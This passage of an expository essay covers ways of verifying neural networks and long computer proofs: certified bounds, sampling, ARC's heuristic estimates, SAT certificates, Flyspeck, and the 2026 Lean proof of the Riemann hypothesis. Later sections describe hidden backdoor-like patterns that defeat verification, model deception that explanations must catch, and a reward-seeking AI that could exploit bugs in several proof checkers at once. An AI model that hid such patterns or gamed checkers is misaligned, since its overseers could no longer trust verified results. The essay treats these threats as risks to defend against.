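The rule lets us prove that the overlaps are small, much as the known structure of the primes let mathematicians prove cancellation. But these overlaps are no smaller than those in the earlier example with 100 active features, so in the worst case they could still add up to more than a feature's own strength. Developers would also have to get the network to use these directions without making it worse at its task.

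### Putting the verifier's bound into training

A more direct approach is to include the proven bound in the training loss. Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how easy they are to verify. For example, one network might compute x as 10x − 9x while another outputs x directly. For x between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives an output range of [−9, 10] for the first and [0, 1] for the second. Both networks have the same ordinary training loss, but adding a penalty for wide intervals favours the second.

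Ladner and Althoff applied this idea to the sparse networks that researchers use as readable imitations of a language model. They first showed how unstable these interpretations can be. In GPT-2, they compared the 20 strongest features before and after replacing one word with a synonym. For one type of imitation, in the worst layer, the two sets shared only 8 or 9 features. When another language model rephrased the whole sentence, the number fell to about 2.

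They then retrained an existing imitation of GPT-2's internal values at layer 6. Training reduces both the ordinary error and the verifier's bound on the discrepancy in a region around each sentence. This certified bound fell by about 90%. The imitation also became easier to read, because the average number of active features fell by 81%, to about 14.

The interpretation itself remained fragile. Of the 20 strongest features for a sentence, the verifier could prove for only 2 or 3 that they would stay among the strongest throughout the region. This is a lower limit, so more may stay there in practice, but it gives a safety auditor little to rely on.

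Ladner and Althoff attribute the result mainly to GPT-2. Replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21% of cases, and a faithful imitation has to change when the model does. An imitation whose features never changed would keep all 20, but it would reveal nothing about the model. If this explanation is right, retraining only the imitation cannot make its features much more stable, and developers would have to make GPT-2 itself more robust.

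### The cost of a different network

Ladner and Althoff left GPT-2 unchanged, so its performance stayed the same. Retraining the model is a larger step, because the proof is then about a different network. Haken could replace a configuration in the four colour proof without changing the theorem, but a proof about a retrained network does not apply to the original. One could try to bound the difference between the two networks' outputs, but that requires following errors through all the layers, which retraining was meant to avoid.

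Developers therefore have to measure the new network's performance again, including on tasks the proof does not cover. A term that looks useless on one set of inputs may matter on another, as the second frequencies in modular addition did for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. Developers also have to check that the old explanation still fits, because retraining may have moved the mechanism to different weights.

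A better guarantee can also come with worse performance. Suppose the original network is 99.9% accurate but has a proven accuracy of only 70%, while the retrained one is 99% accurate and has a proven accuracy of 97%. Retraining has cut the largest error rate the proof allows from 30% to 3%, but the network now makes ten times as many mistakes. The developers of a system that advises doctors, for example, would have to decide whether the stronger guarantee is worth the extra mistakes.

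## Estimating the unexplained part instead of bounding it

Retraining keeps the worst-case guarantee but applies it to a different network. Researchers can also leave the network unchanged and accept a weaker guarantee about the part they cannot explain.

### Running random inputs

A tester can run the network on independent random inputs from the distribution D, and Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading the observed accuracy is likely to be. For n inputs, the chance that the observed accuracy exceeds the true accuracy by t or more is at most

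e^(−2nt²).

With 100,000 inputs, this is one in a million when t = √(13.8/200,000), or about 0.0083. If a Max-of-K network gets 99.92% of the sample right, the tester can state that its true accuracy is at least 99.09%. The probability that this procedure gives a false bound is at most one in a million. The sample covers only 0.6% of the 16.8 million possible inputs, yet the bound is tighter than the cubic proof's 95.31% and the best sub-cubic proof's 70.2%.

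For this network, the proofs still take much less computation than sampling. By the operation counts given earlier, the cubic proof takes 2²⁵ operations and 100,000 runs take about 2⁴⁰. But the sample size needed for a given margin does not depend on the number of possible inputs. For sequences of twenty numbers, 100,000 samples give the same margin of 0.0083, while the cubic proof's bound drops to 88.4%.

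Sampling requires no assumption about the network, only that the inputs are independent draws from the right distribution. However, it is a poor way to rule out rare failures. Even if all 100,000 answers are right, the tester can only conclude, at the same level of confidence, that the failure rate is below about 0.014%, which still allows up to about 2,300 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs. To show that the rate is below one in a billion, the tester would need about 14 billion samples without a failure.

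### Multiplying by random signs

A checker can also use randomness to examine the weights. In his interview with Gross, Filan suggested computing a random sample of the entries in the product of the four remainders instead of all of them. Gross liked the idea and had been looking for a collaborator on it. However, if only one of the 4,096 entries is large, a program that looks at 50 of them has only about a 1% chance of finding it. Random signs avoid this problem because every entry affects the result.

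Let R be the product ABCD, and let s be a list of random signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The program multiplies s by D, then the result by C, then by B, then by A, which gives Rs without forming R. For four 64 × 64 matrices, this takes 16,384 multiplications, compared with 786,432 for the full product. For four matrices of width 4,096, it takes about 3,000 times fewer multiplications than the full product.

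Suppose one row of R has entries r₁, r₂ and so on. The matching entry of Rs is r₁s₁ + r₂s₂ + …. Every sign squares to 1, so the square of this entry is r₁² + r₂² + … plus cross terms such as 2r₁r₂s₁s₂. Since s₁s₂ is equally likely to be +1 or −1, the cross terms average to zero. The average square is therefore r₁² + r₂² + …, the squared length of the row. For the row (3, 1), the possible results are ±4 and ±2. Their squares, 16 and 4, average 10, which is 3² + 1². By averaging the squares over several lists of signs, the program can estimate the squared length of every row, and the sum of these estimates is an estimate of the squared Frobenius norm of R.

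This is only an estimate, but the same calculation also gives a bound. Let r₁ be the entry of R with the largest absolute value. Whatever the other signs are, the two choices of s₁ give results that differ by 2|r₁|, so at least one of them is at least |r₁| in absolute value. Each random list of signs therefore has at least an even chance of producing such a result. After 20 independent lists, the chance that none has done so is at most 1/2²⁰, about one in a million. Except with that probability, the largest absolute value among the results is an upper bound on the absolute value of every entry of R.

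For the four random-sign matrices discussed earlier, this bound is usually about 3.5. That is only slightly better than the best norm bound, which was about 4, and the actual largest entry is about 0.5. But with eight matrices, the corresponding norm bound rises to 64, while this one stays around 4 or 5.

The chance of error comes entirely from the signs the checker draws, so the argument makes no assumption about the weights and works even if the matrices are related. In the chain M, Mᵀ, M, Mᵀ, the rows of the product are about 3.7 times as long as for unrelated matrices, and the entries of Rs grow by about the same factor. But the checker must draw the signs after the weights are fixed, because someone who knew the signs in advance could choose weights whose large entries cancel in these sums.

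The method works only where the calculation is linear, so it cannot pass through a layer of ReLU units. Gross also asked how to combine checks, because several paths through a network use the same matrices. One answer is to add up the checks' chances of failure, which is valid even when they share random signs. If each of a thousand checks has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance that any of them fails is at most 0.1%. Gross had not worked out what bounds a full proof of this kind would give.

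### Presuming independence

A heuristic argument does make an assumption about the weights. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes the rule behind it. If we have probabilities for two events and know nothing about how they are related, we multiply the probabilities to estimate the chance that both happen. If someone later points out a relation, we revise the estimate.

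For example, a random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/log N. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as unrelated, we expect about N/(log N)² pairs of primes that differ by 2. But they are related, because if x is an odd prime then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by other small primes lowers the estimate, and together the known corrections raise it by about 30%.

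The same rule gives N/(log N)² pairs of primes that differ by 1, and so predicts infinitely many of them with probability 1. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano and colleagues conclude that the rule's probabilities measure only the uncertainty due to chance. The probabilities don't account for the possibility that an overlooked relation makes the estimate wrong.

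For a network, the rule lets unexplained terms cancel. Take the earlier hypothetical network, in which the right answer leads by 3 and each of 19 later symbols can raise or lower the lead by 0.2. The worst case is a loss of 3.8, which is more than the lead, so a proof has to count every such input as wrong. If each effect is equally likely to help or hurt and the effects are unrelated, only 191 of the 524,288 combinations remove the lead. The heuristic estimate is therefore about 99.96% accuracy on these inputs. ARC's estimate for the Max-of-K network came closer to the true accuracy than the cubic proof's bound for the same reason.

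The rule goes wrong when two parts of a calculation depend on the same input. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a small logical circuit with three input bits. If we treat all its gates as unrelated, we estimate that it outputs 1 on 30/64 of inputs, or about 47%. The true figure is 25%, and the estimate is too high because the two gates that feed the last one share an input. Interval arithmetic similarly ignores that both terms in x − x are the same, but the range it gives is too wide and still contains the true value, whereas a heuristic estimate can be too high or too low.

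Christiano and colleagues wanted a general procedure that takes any set of arguments about a quantity and returns a best guess. Among other conditions, the guess for a sum should equal the sum of the guesses for its terms, the procedure should respect proofs, and repeating or reordering arguments should not change the guess. In 2022 they knew of no procedure that met all their conditions. One of their attempts often gave probabilities below 0 or above 1.

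### Measuring an explanation in bits

We can judge a proof by its length and the tightness of its bound, but a heuristic argument has no proven bound. ARC proposes adding up how surprising a network's behaviour remains given the explanation and how surprising the explanation itself is. An event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one. Each yes-or-no fact in the explanation that holds for no known reason also adds one bit.

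ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Its top and bottom halves both read all eight inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. We can explain this in more and more detail:

| What we have noticed | Bits in the explanation | Bits still surprising | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
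| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each output is as unpredictable as a coin toss, so its surprise is 1 bit. An OR gate gives TRUE for three of its four possible pairs of inputs, so noticing that gate lowers the surprise of each TRUE output to about 0.415 bits.

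Next, we compare the 15 pairs of corresponding gate inputs in the two halves. Only one input has a NOT gate in each of the first eight pairs, while in the other seven either both inputs have one or neither does. The two halves therefore tend to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE from 75% to about 78%. This refinement barely justifies its 15 extra bits.

The last pattern covers seven pairs of gates and completes the explanation. "Not (A and B)" means the same as "(not A) or (not B)", so the bottom half always gives the opposite of the top half, and one of the two is always TRUE.

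The final explanation is also a proof. The explanation in the second row is not, but it already removes more than half of the surprise. ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and then negating it, so we should not expect a much better explanation. For a trained network, we would compare the total surprise with the amount of selection that training applied. If the total is much higher, the explanation is probably still missing some structure. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. This lets us judge when the remainder is only noise without ruling out every possible pattern.

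### Estimating a random network's average output

ARC's researchers have since produced estimates for whole networks with random weights, as at the start of training. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with n units in every layer. For a given set of random weights, its method estimates the network's average output over normally distributed inputs without running the network on any input.

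Their method, cumulant propagation, carries a statistical summary from layer to layer as a set of numbers called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order describe relations that averages and covariances don't capture, and they are all zero for a normal distribution. The program starts with the cumulants of the inputs. It calculates the new cumulants from the old ones exactly at each matrix and approximately at each layer of ReLU units, keeping only those up to some order K.

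A small example shows what the second-order cumulants contribute. Let x be normally distributed with average 0 and variance 1. One unit computes relu(x), another computes relu(−x), and a third applies relu to the first minus the second. The first two each have an average of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. If we treat them as unrelated, their difference has a variance of 0.682, and we estimate that the third unit's average is 0.33. But one of the two is always zero, which gives them a covariance of −0.159. Including it raises the variance to 0.682 + 2 × 0.159 = 1 and the estimate to 0.40, which is correct because the difference is x.

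In a wide random network, each unit adds up many weakly related terms, so the sum is close to normally distributed and the high-order cumulants matter little. For a fixed number of layers, the mean squared error falls like 1/n^K. Covariances between different units shrink as the network gets wider, but the variance of a single unit does not, so the method needs more accurate formulas for terms in which the same unit appears repeatedly. When Wu and colleagues removed these formulas and one other correction, the error stopped falling with width.

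To reach a mean squared error of 1/N, sampling needs about N runs of about n² operations each. The best version of cumulant propagation needs only about Nn operations, fewer by a factor of n if constants are ignored. Wu and colleagues proved this for networks whose non-linear functions are polynomials, when N is at least about n². They tested the method on ReLU networks.

At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers and K = 4, the highest order tested, they began to do worse than sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that in some cases with four layers, the method matched sampling's error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It often took longer to run because the researchers had not seriously tried to optimise it for hardware.

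Cumulant propagation does especially well on rare events. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues changed the last non-linear step so that it output 1 if its input exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, and estimated how often it would output 1. Sampling could run 5,695 inputs with the same amount of computation, and it does worse than guessing zero for events rarer than about 1 in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a typical error of less than 30% for events a hundred times rarer, about two in a million. It still beat all the alternatives tested until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

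ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple reason why structure helps with estimation. Suppose a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. We would need about 10¹⁸ samples to see the disaster once, but we can estimate each condition's probability separately with about a million samples and multiply the results.

### Why trained networks remain out of reach

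The guarantee for cumulant propagation applies to the average error over randomly drawn weights. Training selects weights that do something unusual, so the important relations may appear only in high-order cumulants.

Suppose twenty units output independent random signs and a twenty-first outputs their product. Any twenty of these values are independent, so every cumulant up to order 20 is the same as if all 21 were independent. Only a cumulant of order 21 reveals the relation. A random network is very unlikely to contain such a pattern, but training could create one if it helped with the task. With a few hundred units, there are far too many groups of 21 to check.

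As a remedy, ARC proposes giving the estimating program "advice" about which high-order relations to track, and updating the advice at each training step. In 2025 ARC reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the second set of weights is trained. ARC did not expect cumulant propagation to work even for these networks, and was developing another method.

Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates may get worse as the weights become less random.

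Later work has mostly continued to focus on random problems. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods that roughly match or beat sampling on several of these, such as counting the solutions of random logical formulas. ARC also launched a public contest with AIcrowd, a company that runs such competitions, to find better estimates for random networks. The warm-up round used networks of width 256 with eight hidden layers, the depth at which ARC's own method had begun to fail. ARC wrote in the contest announcement that good estimates for trained networks are hard to design "even for tiny models".

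### Whether to give up on proofs

ARC considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal, partly because proving the absence of a pattern is so hard. ARC illustrates this with the question of how often 0 appears among the digits of π. Assuming the digits behave randomly immediately gives an estimate of one in ten, but proving it is much harder.

Gross is more hopeful about scaling up proofs, and told Filan that he had not yet found a fundamental obstacle to it. But he would change the network to keep the guarantee, whereas ARC would accept an estimate.

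Gross also suggested a combination, based on his own reading of heuristic arguments rather than ARC's. Researchers would prove what the structured parts of the network do, then use sampling or default assumptions for the rest. If they bound the remainder with random signs, the theorem holds except for a small, known chance of error, but if they presume independence, the chance that a missed pattern makes the result false is unknown. Random signs are therefore better wherever the remainder is linear, and presuming independence is most useful where nothing else works.

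### Overlooked and hidden patterns

An overlooked pattern can make a heuristic estimate completely wrong. Christiano and colleagues apply the presumption of independence to Fermat's equation a³ + b³ = c³ in positive whole numbers. The resulting estimate is that there are infinitely many solutions with probability 1, but only about three among numbers up to a million. A search of that range finds none, but this would happen about 5% of the time if the estimate were right, so the search alone does not refute it. The estimate overlooks the fact that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all.

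In another case, a later proof supports the presumption's estimate. A researcher at ARC, in a personal overview of its work, considers whether numbers have an even or odd number of prime factors. If we score even counts as +1 and odd counts as −1, and presume that the scores are unrelated, their sum up to N should typically be about √N. When the overview appeared, nobody had proved that the sum stays this small, although the Riemann hypothesis would imply it. Alpöge's Lean library now contains a proof of the hypothesis, so the sum does not grow appreciably faster than √N.

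For common behaviour, we can test an estimate by comparing it with the frequency in a sample. If they differ by more than chance allows, the explanation is incomplete. We can't do this for very rare events, where the estimates would be most useful. In the example of the disaster with three conditions, if the conditions always occur together, the true probability is 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻¹⁸, so the estimate is too low by a factor of a trillion. A test on 10,000 inputs would almost certainly not reveal the error.

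Someone could also hide a pattern deliberately. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn more from its code than from running it. Christiano and colleagues describe how to build a scrambled circuit that may or may not give a different output on one secret input, without anyone being able to tell efficiently which is the case. If someone scrambled a network's weights like this, nobody could find a useful proof about the secret input either. But the attempt at a proof would end in a weak bound, which would show the user that something is unexplained, whereas a heuristic estimate could give a tiny failure rate with no sign of the gap.

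Selective advice is another risk, even if all of it is true. Suppose three unknown numbers are each +1 or −1, so our best guess for their sum is 0. Someone proves that the first is +1, and we raise our guess to 1. If the other two are −1, the sum is −1 and the proof has made our guess worse. A person who knows all three numbers can choose to reveal only the misleading one.

ARC proposes to deal with hidden patterns by watching training and recording each piece of structure as it enters the weights, before it becomes hidden. This requires access to the whole training process, so it would not help someone who receives only the finished network. The approach is also mostly a plan. According to the overview, ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and continued failure to find good small examples would be "a huge red flag".

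David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, became very sceptical of the plan. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he questions how an automatic search would select what to explain. It would need to explain any deception by the model, even if the deception contributed nothing to performance, without also explaining countless unimportant details. Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC no longer tries to choose what to explain. It now wants one explanation, about as large as the network, that helps to answer any typical question about the network. He acknowledged that this makes the goal more ambitious.

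Christiano has since become ARC's executive director. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he writes that the behaviour of trained networks very probably has good explanations, but he sees less than a 50% chance that finding them is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

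## How mathematicians came to trust the computed part

A proof should rule out the hidden errors that a heuristic estimate allows, but nobody can check a long computation by reading it. Mathematicians have found several ways to deal with this problem, and the stronger ones require less trust.

### Referees

The usual safeguard is refereeing, in which other experts read a proof before a journal publishes it. A panel of 12 referees worked for years on the 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture. According to an account by Jeffrey Lagarias, quoted in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015), the referees checked many specific assertions in detail, found them essentially correct every time, and became strongly convinced that the approach was sound. But they could not reliably check every step, and the full proof appeared in 2006 without their complete certification.

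Checking a random sample of a proof's assertions, like testing a network on random inputs, gives better evidence that the proof is mostly right than that it contains no error. If exactly one of 10,000 assertions is false, referees who check 500 of them at random have a 95% chance of missing it.

### Independent programs

Appel and Haken's proof of the four colour theorem met similar doubts. Robertson, Sanders and colleagues give two reasons why mathematicians had not fully accepted it. Nobody could verify the computer's part by hand, and as far as they knew, nobody had independently checked all of the part meant to be checked by hand.

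Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas made the programs for their proof of the four colour theorem public, and Gašper Fijavž wrote separate programs to check the same claims. Two programmers are unlikely to make the same slip, so agreement between their programs is good evidence against coding errors. It is weaker evidence against errors in the paper that the programs follow. If the paper left out one of the patterns that Kempe chains can form, both programs would leave it out too.

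The second proof also uses different configurations and discharging rules, so a mistake in Appel and Haken's list would not affect it. It therefore increases confidence in the theorem but not in the 1976 proof.

### Repeating a search

Agreement between programs can also hide errors, as a problem in geometry shows. A projective plane of order n is a set of points and lines in which any two points lie on exactly one line, any two lines meet in exactly one point, and every line has n + 1 points. The smallest has order 2, with seven points and seven lines. A plane of order 10 would have 111 points and 111 lines. Planes exist for every order from 2 to 9 except 6, which theory rules out, so 10 is the first order that theory leaves uncertain.

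In 1989, Clement Lam, Larry Thiel and Stanley Swiercz completed a computer search that found no projective plane of order 10. The hardest part took about 27 months on one machine and three months on a Cray supercomputer. An independent search in 2011 also found none.

If a search finds a plane, anyone can check it. But if no plane exists, a correct program and one that skips cases by mistake will both report finding nothing.

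In *A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem*, Bright, Cheung and colleagues (2020) compared their intermediate results with those of two earlier searches, one by Lam's team and one from 2011. Each search fills in a table that records which points lie on which lines. All three found 66 essentially different ways to fill one corner of the table, and simpler arguments rule out 21 of these. For the other 45, the next step is to list every essentially different way to fill the block below the corner. Lam's team counted 639,624 ways, Bright and colleagues counted 639,075, and the 2011 search produced a third total that matches neither.

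The two totals differ by less than 0.1%, but only because larger differences partly cancel. In one case, Lam's team counted 1,010 arrangements where Bright and colleagues counted 505, exactly half. If the older search counted each arrangement twice, it wasted time but missed nothing. In another case, Lam's team counted 5,958 and Bright and colleagues counted 8,040. If the newer count is right, the older search may have missed about 2,000 arrangements, any of which might have led to a plane.

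Bright and colleagues could not determine the cause, because the code and data from the earlier searches are no longer available. The theorem stands because their own search also found no plane, not because the first two searches agreed.

### Certificates

The newer search also produced certificates, which let other people check the result without trusting the search program. Bright and colleagues used SAT solvers, which are programs that take a list of conditions on true-or-false variables and look for values that satisfy them all. If no such values exist, the solver can write out a proof of that.

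The best-known example is the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem. Can we colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour? Heule, Kullmann and Marek proved in *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016) that we cannot, even if we colour only the numbers from 1 to 7,825. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes.

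That proof is a long list of new conditions, each of which a checker can verify with a simple test. For example, one could add the condition that 7, 9, 12, 16 and 24 are not all red. To test it, the checker assumes that they are all red and follows the consequences:

1. 9² + 12² = 15², so 15 must be blue.
2. 12² + 16² = 20², so 20 must be blue.
3. 15² + 20² = 25², so 25 must be red.
4. 7² + 24² = 25², but 7, 24 and 25 are now all red.

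This is a contradiction, so the new condition is correct and later steps can use it. The proof is complete when the checker reaches a contradiction without assuming anything. (The format also allows steps that rule out some valid colourings, as long as at least one would survive if any existed.)

Finding the proof is difficult because the solver could derive an enormous number of conditions, few of which help. Solvers use complicated rules of thumb to choose among them, and people have rewritten their code many times to make it faster. The checker needs neither the rules nor the optimised code. If a bug makes the solver write down a condition that does not follow, the checker rejects that line. So nobody has to trust the solver, just as nobody has to trust the source of the matrix R in Rump's test.

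Checking a proof is simpler than finding one, but it can take longer. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second verification of the triples result, split into a million cases. Recreating the proof took 508 processor-days, converting it to a more detailed format took 871, and checking it took 2,608. The checker was slow partly because it had itself been formally proved correct. For the projective plane, Bright and colleagues needed about 17,000 core-hours to find the main proofs and 33,000 to check them.

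Other computations have much shorter certificates. Hales and colleagues give a small example from linear programming, the method that eliminates most cases in the Kepler proof. Suppose that someone claims no numbers x and y satisfy all three of these conditions:

- x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15
- x + y ≤ 6
- x ≥ 5

The proof is to multiply the second condition by 1.42 and add it to the first, which cancels the y terms and leaves 2.42x ≤ 11.67. So x is at most about 4.82, which contradicts x ≥ 5. The multipliers 1 and 1.42 are the whole certificate. In the Kepler proof, ordinary software finds approximate multipliers, and another program adjusts them until the variables cancel exactly.

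A certificate proves only that a list of conditions has no solution. Someone still has to show that the list expresses the original problem. This is easy for the Pythagorean triples, where each triple gives two conditions, one ruling out all red and the other all blue. For the projective plane, it takes a 1974 theorem about what such a plane would have to contain, and scripts that write out hundreds of thousands of problems. Bright and colleagues point out that neither the theorem nor the scripts have a formal proof.

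### Why a small checker is enough

A formal proof can cover these remaining steps too. People write the whole argument, including the reasoning that links the computation to the theorem, in a language that a proof checker can process.

HOL Light, the system that Hales and colleagues used for most of their work, shows why the checker can be small. It has three mathematical axioms and ten basic rules of inference. Under one rule, for example, if two statements are equal and the first is a theorem, so is the second. A core program of a few hundred lines, called the kernel, applies these rules. The rest of the system is much larger and includes programs that search for proofs, but only the kernel can create an object that the system treats as a theorem.

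A search program with a bug may therefore fail to find a proof, or may prove something other than what its user wanted. It cannot create a false theorem unless the kernel also has an error, so people can concentrate on checking the kernel, however long the proofs become. John Harrison, who wrote HOL Light, has formally verified a version of its kernel.

### Gonthier's proof and Flyspeck

Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four colour theorem in 2005, using the proof assistant Coq. He followed the proof by Robertson and colleagues but had to rebuild its foundations. Informal proofs rely on pictures of maps and on facts such as the Jordan curve theorem, by which a closed loop separates its inside from its outside. This theorem looks obvious but is hard to prove for arbitrary curves.

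Gonthier (2008) explains in *The Four Colour Theorem: Engineering of a Formal Proof* that he used hypermaps, which describe a drawing without any geometry. In a simple version, we cut each edge into two halves. For each half, we record the other half of its edge, the next half around its vertex, and the next half around its region. A triangle has six halves, and following these links gives three edges, three vertices and two regions. Euler's formula holds because vertices minus edges plus regions is 3 − 3 + 2 = 2. We can take this formula as the definition of a drawing without crossings, so a computer can check that a drawing has none by counting its vertices, edges and regions.

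In 2003 Hales announced a similar project for the Kepler conjecture, called Flyspeck, which an international team finished in 2014. The team also used hypermaps, and divided up space differently, using rules that were easier to formalise. The original proof used computers only where hand calculation was impractical, but the new one used them freely, which eliminated many laborious lemmas.

| Part of the proof | Amount to check | Computing time |
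|---|---|---|
| Main argument | One theorem that assumes the results of the computations | About 5 hours |
| List of possible graphs | About 2 billion graphs, of which 18,762 remained | A few hours |
| Linear programs | 43,078 | About 15 hours |
| Nonlinear inequalities | More than 23,000 | About 5,000 hours |

The inequalities took so long because HOL Light's kernel had to derive each sum or product as a theorem instead of using the processor's built-in arithmetic. As with certificates, an ordinary program first searched for a good way to divide up the region, and the formal check then used that division.

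The team corrected hundreds of small errors. The most significant was in a central estimate of the original proof, and Hales and five co-authors repaired it in *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009). The team also found a bug in the program that had listed the possible graphs. The original calculation never reached the faulty code, but the bug caused an early draft of the new proof to miss two graphs. Spot checks of the 1998 output could not have revealed the bug, because that output was correct.

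Hales and colleagues formalised a different proof from the 1998 one, so they do not claim that the 1998 proof is free of errors. They also describe what readers of their own proof still have to check. They listed the graphs in another proof assistant, Isabelle, and translated the resulting theorem into HOL Light by hand, which they consider the step most likely to contain an error. To list the graphs quickly, Isabelle converted the procedure into an ordinary program and accepted the result of running it, so this part depends on more than a small kernel.

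Someone also has to confirm that the final theorem is the Kepler conjecture, because no kernel can check this. In the formal version, a container of radius r holds at most πr³/√18 + cr² centres of balls of radius 1, for some constant c that may depend on the packing. As r grows, the second term becomes negligible compared with the first. A reader has to see that this is equivalent to the usual claim about density.

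### The Riemann hypothesis: 17 million lines and no paper

These questions became urgent in November 2026, when Alpöge published his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a Lean library of 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. He included a four-page note but no conventional paper, so referees had no written argument to review.

A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities of Lean and Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, declared full confidence in the proof. They applied four criteria from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had written eight days before the release.

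**The formal statement must match the intended theorem.** Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. He also discusses a collection of results that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem.

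The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easier to check because Mathlib already contained it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it in a journal the year before, so nobody could have written it to suit this proof. It is two lines long: if the zeta function is 0 at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statements of some other theorems depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Buzzard mentions a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of them, and he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

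The code must compile without errors. Lean compiles the files by working through the source code and producing the detailed formal proof, which can require a large machine. Buzzard had earlier run out of memory trying to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he made no claims about it until he had compiled it on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof and obtained the same exported file.

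**The theorem proved must match the intended statement.** According to the Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, Lean's notation is so flexible that a user can redefine the natural numbers and then prove something that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a short file that contained the intended statement and imported only Mathlib. Two independent programs then confirmed that the library had proved exactly that statement.

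One of these programs, Comparator, also checks which axioms a proof uses. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows why this check matters. Lean has a shortcut that runs compiled code and accepts the answer as true. By Lean's definition, taking one byte from a text at an extremely distant position gives an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Someone could therefore prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and use that contradiction to prove any statement.

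The shortcut adds an entry to a proof's list of axioms, so the false proof is easy to recognise. Alpöge's proof used a version of Lean that still had this bug, but Sutherland found that the proof's main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it does not use the shortcut.

**Several independent checkers must accept the proof**, because even a kernel can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kumar produced the disproof with AI assistance. The developers released a fix within an hour of receiving a small example of the bug.

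A separately written checker called nanoda did not have the same bug. But according to the release notes of Lean (2026), Kumar also built a single proof that exploited both this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. If two checkers each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting a bad proof by accident, and their faults are unrelated, the chance that both accept it is one in a million. That calculation does not apply to someone who searches for faults in both, and an AI system rewarded for every accepted proof could do the same. Lean's guidance on validating proofs lists "unaligned AI" among the high-risk cases that call for Comparator and external checkers.

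Two of the checkers for the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, therefore come with formal proofs that neither program can accept a false proof if set theory is sound. Some such assumption is necessary because Gödel showed that a consistent system as strong as Lean's cannot prove its own consistency. Set theory is a natural choice because it underlies most ordinary mathematics.

The checks were fast for a proof this large. The exported file is about 62 gigabytes, and Sutherland reports that con-leche processed it in just over three minutes on 64 processor threads. Nanoda took about 28 minutes on 80 threads.

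Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems, about 76,000 lines long. Rubinstein reports that all six kernels he ran accepted it.

### Knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why

None of these checks explains the theorem. Maier (2026) wrote in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* on 23 November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end. Tao ranked it as less "digested" than two other new results. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, said we learn nothing about mathematics from the machine-written formalisation.

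Many mathematicians disliked Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem because they expected such a simple theorem to have a proof that showed why it was true. More than twenty years later, Thomas, one of the four people who found the second proof, still described the theorem as "not yet fully understood" in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*.

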